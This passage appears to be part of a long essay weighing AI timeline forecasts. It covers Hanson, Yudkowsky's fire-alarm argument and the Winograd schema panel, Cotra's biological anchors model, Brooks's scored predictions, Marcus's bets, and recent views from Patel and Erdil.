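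Some of the others are hard to check. Wendy Hall had put progress in computer-assisted training below 1%, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Robotic grasping had certainly improved, though more convincingly in simulation than with real objects. Timothy Meese studied early vision in humans, so his 5% may have referred to scientists' understanding of human eyesight rather than to machine vision. And solving letter puzzles is narrower than reasoning by analogy about everything people do. Even so, the fields that can be checked moved much faster than the method predicted. Language moved fastest, which matters because so much other intellectual work depends on it.

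This counts heavily against the assumption of a steady pace, but much less against the experts. They had described the previous twenty years, and nothing that happened after 2012 shows that their descriptions were wrong. Hanson turned those descriptions into a forecast. He told AI Impacts that past experience would stop being relevant if AI moved into a different regime, with different tools and problems, but in 2019 he didn't believe it had.

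Hanson's most recent forecast with a date is in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were news. He put his median for human-level AI at roughly 2150, decades earlier than his 5–10% figure would imply. He said his uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't happen within thirty years and offered to bet on it. If he was writing in about 2022, a constant yearly chance with a median of 2150 would give around 15% to those thirty years, so he was ruling out a substantial chance that ignorance alone would have left open.

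He had personal reasons for distrusting excitement about AI. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about impressive new AI programs, decided that machines must be close to out-thinking people, and left for Silicon Valley. He was wrong, and he came to believe that every decade since 1950 had produced similarly impressive demonstrations. He preferred to judge progress by what people pay for. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers far more than AI, and he wrote that AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. Income is a better test than impressions because anyone can look up the figures, but the warning can come late. A share of 0.1% looks negligible, yet it would pass one half in nine years if it started doubling every year.

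## The case that confident long forecasts had no model behind them

Hanson at least explained how he got his dates, so anyone could check his reasoning. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people who called AGI distant had no model of progress in machine learning, not even a bad one. He thought the same of most people who called AGI near.

Yudkowsky was arguing against people who held that AGI was too far off for useful safety work, which could start once AGI came closer. He doubted that they would ever get a signal that it had. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concluded that people who see smoke hold back for fear of looking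 foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does. He argued that no advance short of AGI would work like a fire alarm, because somebody could always say that the task had been easier than it looked.

### Wright and Fermi

Yudkowsky claims that, historically, not seeing how to build something has felt the same fifty years before it existed as two years before. People turn that feeling into a forecast, often of fifty years. His main examples are Wilbur Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi.

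Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France in 1908 that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. The story is reliable, since Wright had no reason to invent one against himself, though he was recalling something he had said in low spirits after a bad season of glider trials. The obstacle was much smaller than it had seemed to him then. In the autumn of 1901, the brothers built a wind tunnel, found that the published lift figures they had relied on were wrong, and began designing better wings.

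The Fermi story is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it. He writes that in 1939, three years before building the first nuclear reactor, Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. By the physicist Leo Szilard's account, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi then spent months on experiments that could have proved him wrong, and did. He had doubts, put a number on them and tested them, which is more or less what Yudkowsky wanted from AI researchers. (Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits that he lost the source.)

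Both examples also come from inventions that did arrive soon. Yudkowsky grants that people said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, and this is his point: if experts say it equally often in both cases, it carries no information. Write $s$ for experts saying "decades away". Then

$$\frac{P(\text{near}\mid s)}{P(\text{far}\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{far})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{near})}{P(s\mid\text{far})}$$

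and the last fraction is 1 if the experts talk the same way whatever the truth. Two anecdotes can't establish that. Suppose instead that experts say "decades away" 95% of the time when it's true and 50% of the time when the invention is less than five years off. Someone who started with a 10% chance of "less than five years" should then drop to about 5.5%. With these invented numbers the experts' opinion is worth something, but it comes nowhere near ruling out an early arrival.

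### Other people's knowledge and next year's tools

Yudkowsky also argued that an invention arrives when the best-informed people can make it, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. When Fermi's reactor started up in December 1942, a physicist outside the project could still have thought a reactor was decades away. The argument fits a secret wartime project better than it fits AI research in 2017, much of which became public within months. But it does apply to a professor who can't see how to build AGI and assumes that nobody else in the field can either.

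Yudkowsky's point about tools is stronger. He asked on Twitter how many years back you would have to go to find a time when everything researchers could do with neural networks *at all* could now be done by one graduate student in a week. The most common answer was five years. Researchers never feel their work getting easier, because their employers always pay them to do whatever is currently hard. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had spent years splitting atoms by laborious bombardment, called the idea of getting useful energy from them "moonshine". Yudkowsky thought that heads of AI laboratories were making the same mistake when they argued that AGI was far off because their daily work was difficult.

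A forecaster can expect better tools and still predict a long wait if the remaining problems get harder as quickly as the tools improve. But the forecaster has to argue for this, and Yudkowsky said he had never seen that argument in the articles he was criticising.

### The question to the panel

Yudkowsky's most memorable evidence is an exchange at a conference, where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off and two kept quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident could not be done in the next two years.

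After a silence, two panellists replied, much more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. They named a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and Winograd schemas, a language test on which a recent system had scored between 50% and 60%. The panellist who chose the schemas was "quite confident" that no technique would bring the score to 80 or 90% within two years.

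Yudkowsky doesn't name the conference, but it was probably a January 2017 meeting run by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology. The meeting's programme for 7 January lists a panel on human-level AI that included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who Yudkowsky says was there. If this was the conference, the two years ended on 7 January 2019.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed the test in 2010. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," a reader knows at once that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Nothing else changes, so a program that looks only at grammar or word order will get one version wrong. Guessing scores 50%, while people score around 95%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that it seemed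 reasonable in 2011 to suppose that a machine would need common sense to pass the test.

An earlier survey, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020), gives the scores on the standard set of 273 sentences.

| When | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Neural network built for the 2016 contest | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules plus web searches | 57.1% |
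| 2018 | Fourteen language models combined | 63.7% |
| Early 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | Google's BERT with extra training | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on thousands of similar problems | 90.1% |

So the panellist was right. The best score on the full set in January 2019 was about 64%. In June 2019 a system reached 89.0% on a related set of schemas, and in November *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported a system that passed both 80% and 90% on the standard set at once. The claim held with five months to spare on the related set and ten on the standard one.

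Yudkowsky reported an unexpected "big breakthrough" a few months after the panel and linked to a paper with a score of 70%. The score apparently came from a 2017 system, which its makers tested on 70 schemas they had picked for depending on cause and effect. An extended version got 52.8% on the full set, barely better than guessing.

The dates still give his argument some support. A panellist who made the same prediction in December 2017 would have been wrong, as would one who made it in January 2019, when the best score was still 16 points short of 80%. Nothing in the scores up to then indicated a jump to 90% within the year. Some of the improvement came from how researchers posed the task. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020) describes an official BERT-based system that did no better than the 64% achieved by always giving the more common answer on that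 version of the test. A different set-up with a stronger model reached 89%.

The dishwasher prediction is harder to mark, because nobody said how many dishes, whose kitchen, or how often the robot had to succeed.

In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the test's creators that engineers would find clever ways to pass it without solving the problem of understanding. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the creators, concluded that he had been right. When Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote new problems of the same kind and filtered out those with giveaway patterns, the best system scored 79.1%, compared with 94.0% for people. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about chess, arguing that when a computer masters something impressive, we learn partly that the task was easier than we thought. Someone with a long forecast can therefore reasonably change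 the date only a little when a machine reaches a milestone. But if they explain away every milestone like this, no evidence could ever change their forecast.

### Did the silence show that the panel had no model?

I would trust a runner who is certain that nobody will run a marathon in under an hour, even if they can't predict next year's best time.

Yudkowsky asked the panel for the *least* impressive feat that machines would be unable to manage, so they had to locate the exact limit of what machines could do. Any panelist could have named a feat far beyond that limit, such as running a company unaided. Their hesitation about where the limit lay doesn't show that they were wrong about feats far beyond it.

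It is also possible to be sure that AGI won't arrive without being sure of any particular gap. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs twenty abilities, and that each has an 80% chance of arriving within two years, independently of the others. The chance of getting all of them is

$$0.8^{20}\approx 1.2\%$$

A panellist who believed this could be almost 99% confident that there would be no AGI in two years and still have no honest answer to Yudkowsky's question. The weak point is the assumption that the abilities arrive independently. If a single advance brings all twenty together, much as language models brought many at once, the chance of having them all is 80% instead of 1.2%.

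The panellists also had reasons to keep quiet that had nothing to do with their models. "Very confident" could mean 90% or 99%, and they had a few seconds to search every possible feat for the least impressive one. They had little to gain from being right and would be embarrassed if they were wrong. Hassabis was also present, and his laboratory might take up the challenge, as Yudkowsky himself joked. Given these pressures, two honest and tentative answers were a decent response.

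A more basic objection is that the distant future can be easier to forecast than the near future. Climate scientists can say that the 2050s will be warmer than the 1950s without knowing whether it will rain in ten days. The same could hold for AI if progress consists of many small steps. If AGI needs 100 steps, one after another, each taking a year on average but varying a lot (following an exponential distribution), the total is 100 years, give or take about 10. The number of steps completed in the next two years is 2, give or take 1.4. The margin of error is therefore about 10% for the century forecast and 70% for the two-year forecast.

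This works only if the forecaster knows roughly how many steps there are and how long they take. If better tools make every step four times as fast, the total falls to 25 years, and averaging doesn't help because all the steps speed up together. Climate scientists have well-tested physics and long measurement records, but AI researchers in 2017 had no agreed list of what was missing, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write one until the problem was nearly solved. A confident long forecast needs some account of the missing steps, and he was right to ask the panel for one, though his question doesn't prove that long forecasts were baseless. The 2016 survey respondents, whose date moved by decades when the question named occupations instead of tasks, don't seem to have had such an account either.

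The same demand applies to people who are confident that AGI is close. They could face the reverse question: what is the most impressive thing that you are very confident machines *will* do within two years? Yudkowsky thought that people can rarely time an invention more than a year or two ahead, which leaves no room for certainty about AGI in five years, and his own bold forecasts need the same scrutiny. His argument about tools does imply that someone who pictures only today's tools will tend to guess too late, but it provides no estimate of how late.

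### A long forecast with a model

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known long forecast that did come with a model. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She posted her answer in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) and warned that it might contain errors.

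Cotra forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated when a developer could afford the computation needed to train it. The research group Epoch AI describes her method step by step.

She began by asking how much computation the job would take using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, but the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she looked for ways to estimate the computation that went into producing a brain. She chose six "biological anchors" and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

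| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
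| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. "Horizon" is how long it takes to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. This is immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run research projects, which therefore needs far more computation for each lesson. For comparison, GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations to train.

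Cotra then estimated what developers could afford. She assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Leaving out some limits that she set on these trends, the affordable amount in year $t$, measured in operations using 2020 methods, is

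$$E(t)=\text{dollars}\times\text{operations per dollar}\times\text{gain from better methods}$$

and the chance that transformative AI is affordable by then is

$$P(t)=\sum_i w_i\,P\big(C_i\le E(t)\big)$$

where $C_i$ is the computation required under anchor $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The result was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 so as not to sound too precise.

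This long forecast still included a one-in-twelve chance of an upheaval within ten years, so it was hardly a dismissal. Other people could also check parts of it long before 2052.

### The revision of 2022

Two years later, some months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. One reason was that she had been picturing a machine that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, and now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers would quickly build the rest. The lower requirement made the short-horizon anchor more plausible, because programming gives quick feedback. She had also underestimated, by a factor of almost ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. And on some benchmarks machines had improved faster than forecasters expected, though she was unsure how much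 weight to give this.

### What went wrong with the numbers

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, and had roughly foreseen the boom in data centres. Her large mistake was to assume that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%, a factor of three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three separate estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, which is consistent with that figure.

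Cotra had based her figure mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower pace, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can target directly than on general ability. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate, since even the unadjusted figure of about 68% a year would have been much too low. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

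A rough calculation shows how much it mattered. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in her model at around twelve factors of ten. If effective computation grows by a factor of $g$ each year, covering that distance takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g}\ \text{years}$$

Alexander says that Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, and that the measured figure was 10.7. Counting from 2020, the wait is about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. (Cotra's own median was later than either because she expected growth to slow.) In 2025 John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, and the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

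Cotra's median of 2052 could still be right. Measurements have refuted some of her inputs, but the date is still 26 years away, and Alexander's view that it "no longer seems plausible" rests partly on newer forecasts whose dates haven't passed either. If AGI takes until the 2050s, her forecast will have been right because another mistake cancelled out her mistaken growth rate.

The width of her forecast is easier to criticise. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that she had entered single values instead of ranges for trends such as the gain from better methods. This treated guesses as if they were known. If she had allowed for methods improving by anywhere from 30% to 200% a year, the model would have given more weight to early dates and made it obvious which number most needed more research.

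David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a different weakness. Cotra had estimated how far the methods of 2020 fell short of the brain by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She concluded that the methods were worse by a factor of about 300. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contained little information about AI in 2020. This flaw in the reasoning is serious, but its effect on the forecast is small, because a factor of 300 amounts to about four and a half years at growth of 3.6 times a year.

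Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He repeated his point that people rarely predict correctly when an invention will arrive, and he expected some new method to make the comparison with brains irrelevant well before 2050. Alexander replies that no such method has appeared, and that progress has followed measurable trends much as Cotra assumed. That is mostly fair, although since 2024 developers have gained a lot by letting models reason at length before they answer, which Cotra's model didn't include. Yudkowsky was right that her date looked too late, but he offered no calculation that anyone could correct. Crox could replace the faulty numbers in Cotra's model and get a new date.

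Some readers suspect that the mood around Cotra influenced her forecast as much as her calculations did, and that if she had used a higher estimate of how fast methods improve, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded respectable. Alexander came to doubt this, because the image-recognition study was almost the only one she could have used. But her 2022 revision changed several other assumptions, and she could have made those changes in 2020. Cotra raised the problem herself in 2022, writing that most of her friends and colleagues expected AGI soon, that they had told her for two years that her dates were too late, and that she spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow.

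## The case that the sceptics were right about general intelligence

Cotra worried that she heard too much from people who expected AGI soon. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who answered 2200 for Ford's book, is harder to sway. He has worked in AI since 1976, has seen several waves of excitement collapse, and thinks the present one is the craziest. Brooks and other sceptics accept that recent systems do impressive things, but argue that this doesn't show AGI is near, because people are bad at guessing what else an impressive machine can do.

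Brooks (2017) lists confusing performance with competence among seven mistakes that people make when predicting AI. If a stranger translates a page of Russian for you, you can assume that she could also tell you what the page was about. We make the same kind of assumption about machines, and it is often wrong.

In May 2019, Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that AGI was very far off. An AGI could certainly drive a car, he wrote, so AGI can't arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would spread "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI must be further away than that, and wished he had given Martin Ford a date of 2300.

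The argument is valid, but it proves much less than he wanted. Thirty to fifty years from 2019 is 2049 to 2069, and the argument gives no reason to expect a further two centuries of delay. Urmson also seems to have been describing how long driverless cars would take to spread. A commenter quoted another interview in which he expected small deployments within five years, though Brooks replied that these wouldn't be cars that could go anywhere. The argument also needs a definition of AGI that includes driving. If AGI means doing the full range of intellectual work, a machine could qualify and still drive very badly.

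### The list of 2018

Brooks deserves much more attention than this argument. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score it every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He used three labels. "BY 2027" means something will happen by 2027. "NET 2027" ("no earlier than") means it won't happen before 2027, if at all. "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means it won't happen before 2050.

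The outcomes below come from Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and his August 2026 revision, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Outcome, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: large language models, in 2023 |
| Press and researchers stop using the Turing test to measure progress | NET 2022 | Right |
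| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic: the long-term context is missing |
| A robot that gets around almost any US home | Lab NET 2026, products NET 2030 and NET 2035 | No lab demonstration yet |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No demonstration; 2028 marked right early |
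| A robot that helps old people wash, get out of bed and use the toilet | NET 2028 | Marked right early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open; very slow progress |
| An AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |
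| A driverless taxi that goes from anywhere to anywhere in part of a city | NET 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Marked right early |

In August 2026 Brooks marked seven entries across the three subjects, two of them in robotics, before their dates because he could no longer see how they might fail. Nineteen remain open. Five of these are "not in my lifetime", and the rest have dates up to 2048.

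He judges that his predictions have held up pretty well, though they were a little too optimistic. He did better than the people he was arguing with. He keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those has come true, even late.

A "no earlier than" prediction comes true when nothing happens, though, so it can fail only by being too pessimistic. Four of the robotics deadlines in the table have either passed or been marked early: the home robot in the lab, parcel delivery in the lab and in use, and care for the elderly. Say that Brooks gave each a 5% chance of being beaten, that an excited executive gave 90%, and that a mild sceptic gave 20%. (He gave no probabilities, so these are invented.) If the four were independent, the results would favour Brooks over the executive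 and over the mild sceptic by factors of

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.10}\right)^4\approx 8{,}100\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(\frac{0.95}{0.80}\right)^4\approx 2$$

The items on Brooks's list aren't independent, since one good robot hand would help with most of them, so both factors should be smaller. The list is strong evidence against the hype of 2017, but it barely helps anyone choose between AGI in 2060 and AGI in 2300.

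### Generous marking

In 2025 Brooks added a grade, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened but, in his view, haven't. Waymo, a Google company, runs taxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, eight years before the date in his forecast. He doesn't count them as driverless because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open.

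Some readers found this too convenient. In calvinfo's Hacker News forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a user called bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo reported about 10,000 miles between disengagements in 2024. Another user, who had apparently worked on such systems, answered that only a return to manual control counts as a disengagement, not remote advice, and that the companies keep secret how often they give remote advice. Bhelkey then agreed that a car needing help every ten or twenty minutes wouldn't qualify. Brooks has a point about Waymo, but outsiders can't tell how much it matters.

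Bhelkey's other complaint is harder to answer. Brooks refused to count small four-legged robots as home robots because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful. Neither condition was in the 2018 entry, and a lab demonstration hardly needs to be safe for children. Other readers defended him by arguing that such robots scramble over clutter when they should go around it, which is a good defence but not the one Brooks gave.

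The most generous mark may be the one for the "next big thing". The entry was for something *beyond* deep learning, and large language models are deep learning. Brooks explains in the 2026 scorecard that they are the same kind of network with many more layers. He deserves some credit for expecting a big change between 2023 and 2027 and for saying that someone was already working on it. But he admits he had no idea it would be language models, and at the start of 2023, a month after the release of ChatGPT, he was still guessing that it would be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

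In August 2026 he relaxed his rule for the fifty-city prediction to count taxis with remote helpers. The prediction still holds easily, because Waymo expected to reach ten cities in 2026 and would need to reach fifty in 2027 to disprove it. Under the same relaxed rule, his 2032 prediction for a single city would be wrong.

Judging machines strictly doesn't always improve his score. He decided that chatbots still lack long-term context, so his forecast of a conversational agent counted as wrong. A more lenient judge might have passed chatbots, because developers have given them some memory of earlier conversations.

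His biggest surprise was in spaceflight. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he wrote the list and 582 times eight years later, which he calculates as growth of 38% a year. He had made no prediction about this growth, but its speed matters here because much of his scepticism rests on how slowly complicated technology spreads.

The list also has no entry for programming, mathematics or writing, where machines have improved most. Brooks came closest in the 2017 essay, when he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course. He concluded that machines were a long way from writing better AI than people do. That was true in 2017, but within nine years machines had closed the gap on the measure Brooks himself had chosen. By 2026 models were finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day, and Brooks praised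 coding assistants for "real progress" in a "high impact, but narrow" field.

### Marcus and his bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of language models, has made claims about them that are easier to test. "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", his essay of March 2022, underestimated what neural networks would be able to do, but its complaint that making them bigger wouldn't stop them from inventing facts still has some force. In January 2025 he correctly predicted that there would be no AGI that year, though this was a fairly safe prediction.

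In 2022 Marcus also offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that machines wouldn't manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in any kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description, and convert ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk never accepted the bet, which Marcus might have lost. The last task looks done or nearly so. In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude then cut the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Whether machines pass the film, novel and code tasks now depends mostly on how strictly a judge reads words like "reliably" and "bug-free", since few human programmers write 10,000 lines without a bug. Machines are not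 close to cooking in any kitchen, but they could meet Marcus's terms without it because they need only three of the five tasks.

A second bet, made at the end of 2024, is still open. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list keeps most of the earlier tasks, drops the cooking task, and adds legal briefs without invented cases, accurate short biographies, quick mastery of almost any new video game, Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level discoveries. Marcus wins if AI fails at three. The fiction and video game tasks alone could supply those failures, although Claude's theorem gives Brundage a decent argument about the discoveries.

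The stakes say more about Brundage's confidence than about Marcus's. Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if he loses and Brundage pays $20,000, so the bet is fair to Marcus if his chance of winning is only

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000+20{,}000}\approx 9\%$$

Brundage needed to be at least 91% sure.

### Why the first feats to fall mislead

In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and could do nothing else. The match showed that chess requires less general intelligence than Hofstadter had thought, and it brought researchers little closer to building a generally intelligent machine.

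Sceptics think this keeps happening, and there is a good statistical reason to expect it. People judge a feat by how clever a person must be to do it, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Machines first achieve the feats that are easiest for them. So among feats that people find equally impressive, the first that machines achieve will be the one whose difficulty people overestimated most.

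Imagine a hundred feats that everyone rates at 10 on some scale of difficulty, while their real difficulty for machines is spread evenly from 4 to 16. When a share $f$ of them has fallen, machines have reached level

$$m=4+12f$$

Machines achieve the first feat at about level 4, but newspapers go by the feat's reputation and report that machines have reached level 10. Machines are at level 5.2 when they have achieved a tenth of the feats, and they reach level 10 only when they have achieved half. From then on, judging by reputation makes machines look *weaker* than they are.

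So the argument is strong when a machine has managed one or two famous feats and useless when it has managed most of them. The share matters, and it can only be measured against a list made in advance, because otherwise people remember the feats machines have managed and forget the rest. Machines have managed about none of the robot abilities on Brooks's list, but perhaps around half of Marcus's ten tasks. To judge how close AGI is, a reader has to decide which list looks more like the whole range of human work.

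### When one system gains many abilities

Deep Blue's engineers built a machine to play chess, whereas engineers in 2026 train one system and find that it has improved at almost everything. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that OpenAI's GPT-6 can do "basically everything way better than GPT-3". The methods generalise too. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, for translation, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other tasks.

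The comparison with chess is considerably weaker because the same system, GPT-6, proves theorems, writes code and summarises contracts. Its good performance on one task is therefore better evidence of competence on others than a chess program's was in 1997.

But there is still a selection effect. Developers can train a model most easily where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof or a program, so those abilities arrive first, whatever their reputation. Patel concedes that GPT-6 is narrow too, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. This looks like the narrow success of chess programs, extended from one game to a whole class of problems. Success on checkable problems is good evidence that a model can solve other checkable problems, but much weaker evidence that it can do the work of a nurse or a manager, where nobody can quickly tell whether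 a decision was right.

### Theorems, laundry and new employees

The evidence from mathematics favours the optimists about as strongly as they could wish. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (October 2026) that models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, Brune and van Erven (2026) expect people to remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed.

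Sceptics can reply that proving theorems isn't all of mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is very little evidence yet of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Both are right, because AI can lack abilities that a complete mathematician needs and still do a great deal of mathematics.

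Brooks says no laboratory has shown a robot suitable for the home that can cross a cluttered room and manage even a single step. Companies film humanoid robots dancing, but on hard floors and with rehearsed moves. Whenever the robots handle objects in front of visitors, he says, a person is controlling them remotely. He thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data, mostly pictures, when skilled hands depend on touch and force. Brooks has a commercial interest in the argument because he runs a company that sells a different kind of robot, but he has also built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories.

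Reliability is a problem even for machines that perform well on ordinary days. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark light as a stop sign, and they got past more than 7,000 of them, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human. So many requests came at once that replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A system like this can pass nearly every test and still fail across a city on the same evening, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes.

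Learning on the job may be the most important gap, because people acquire most of their usefulness at work that way, and they have to keep their old skills while they learn new ones. A developer can keep training a model on one company's tasks, but after several hundred small updates the model starts to lose abilities it had before, as the engineer Charlie O'Neill explained in a discussion reported in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (the title asks how far away self-improving AI is). Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, does less damage but also teaches the model less.

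### Patel changes his mind, and Erdil moves less

This gap was Patel's own reason for doubt. In June 2025 he published ["Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner"], subtitled "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". His earlier estimate was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the notes to an episode of the Limitless Podcast. On 13 November 2026 he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

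He still thought that models couldn't learn on the job, but he had decided that this might not matter for long. He had seen in mathematics how quickly AI can improve on well-defined problems, and he thought AI research consisted largely of such problems. A developer can measure whether a new training recipe works, for example by how well the model predicts text it has never seen, without an elegant theory of why it works. Automated researchers could then keep trying ideas and make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Presumably they would also solve learning on the job during that year.

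Patel has evidence for the first half of this claim. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The second half of the claim is an extrapolation. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answered, objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel's examples of good measures don't show that the rest of intelligence can be measured as neatly.

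*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many others who also moved their dates after METR's report. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but thought that the developers had been saying the same thing for months, and that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case when it was only a serious possibility.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looked at the same year and still forecast a much later date. His median for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil mainly doubts the second half of Patel's argument, that better AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips and data would speed up progress enough to set off a long chain of further improvements. He gives that a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years.

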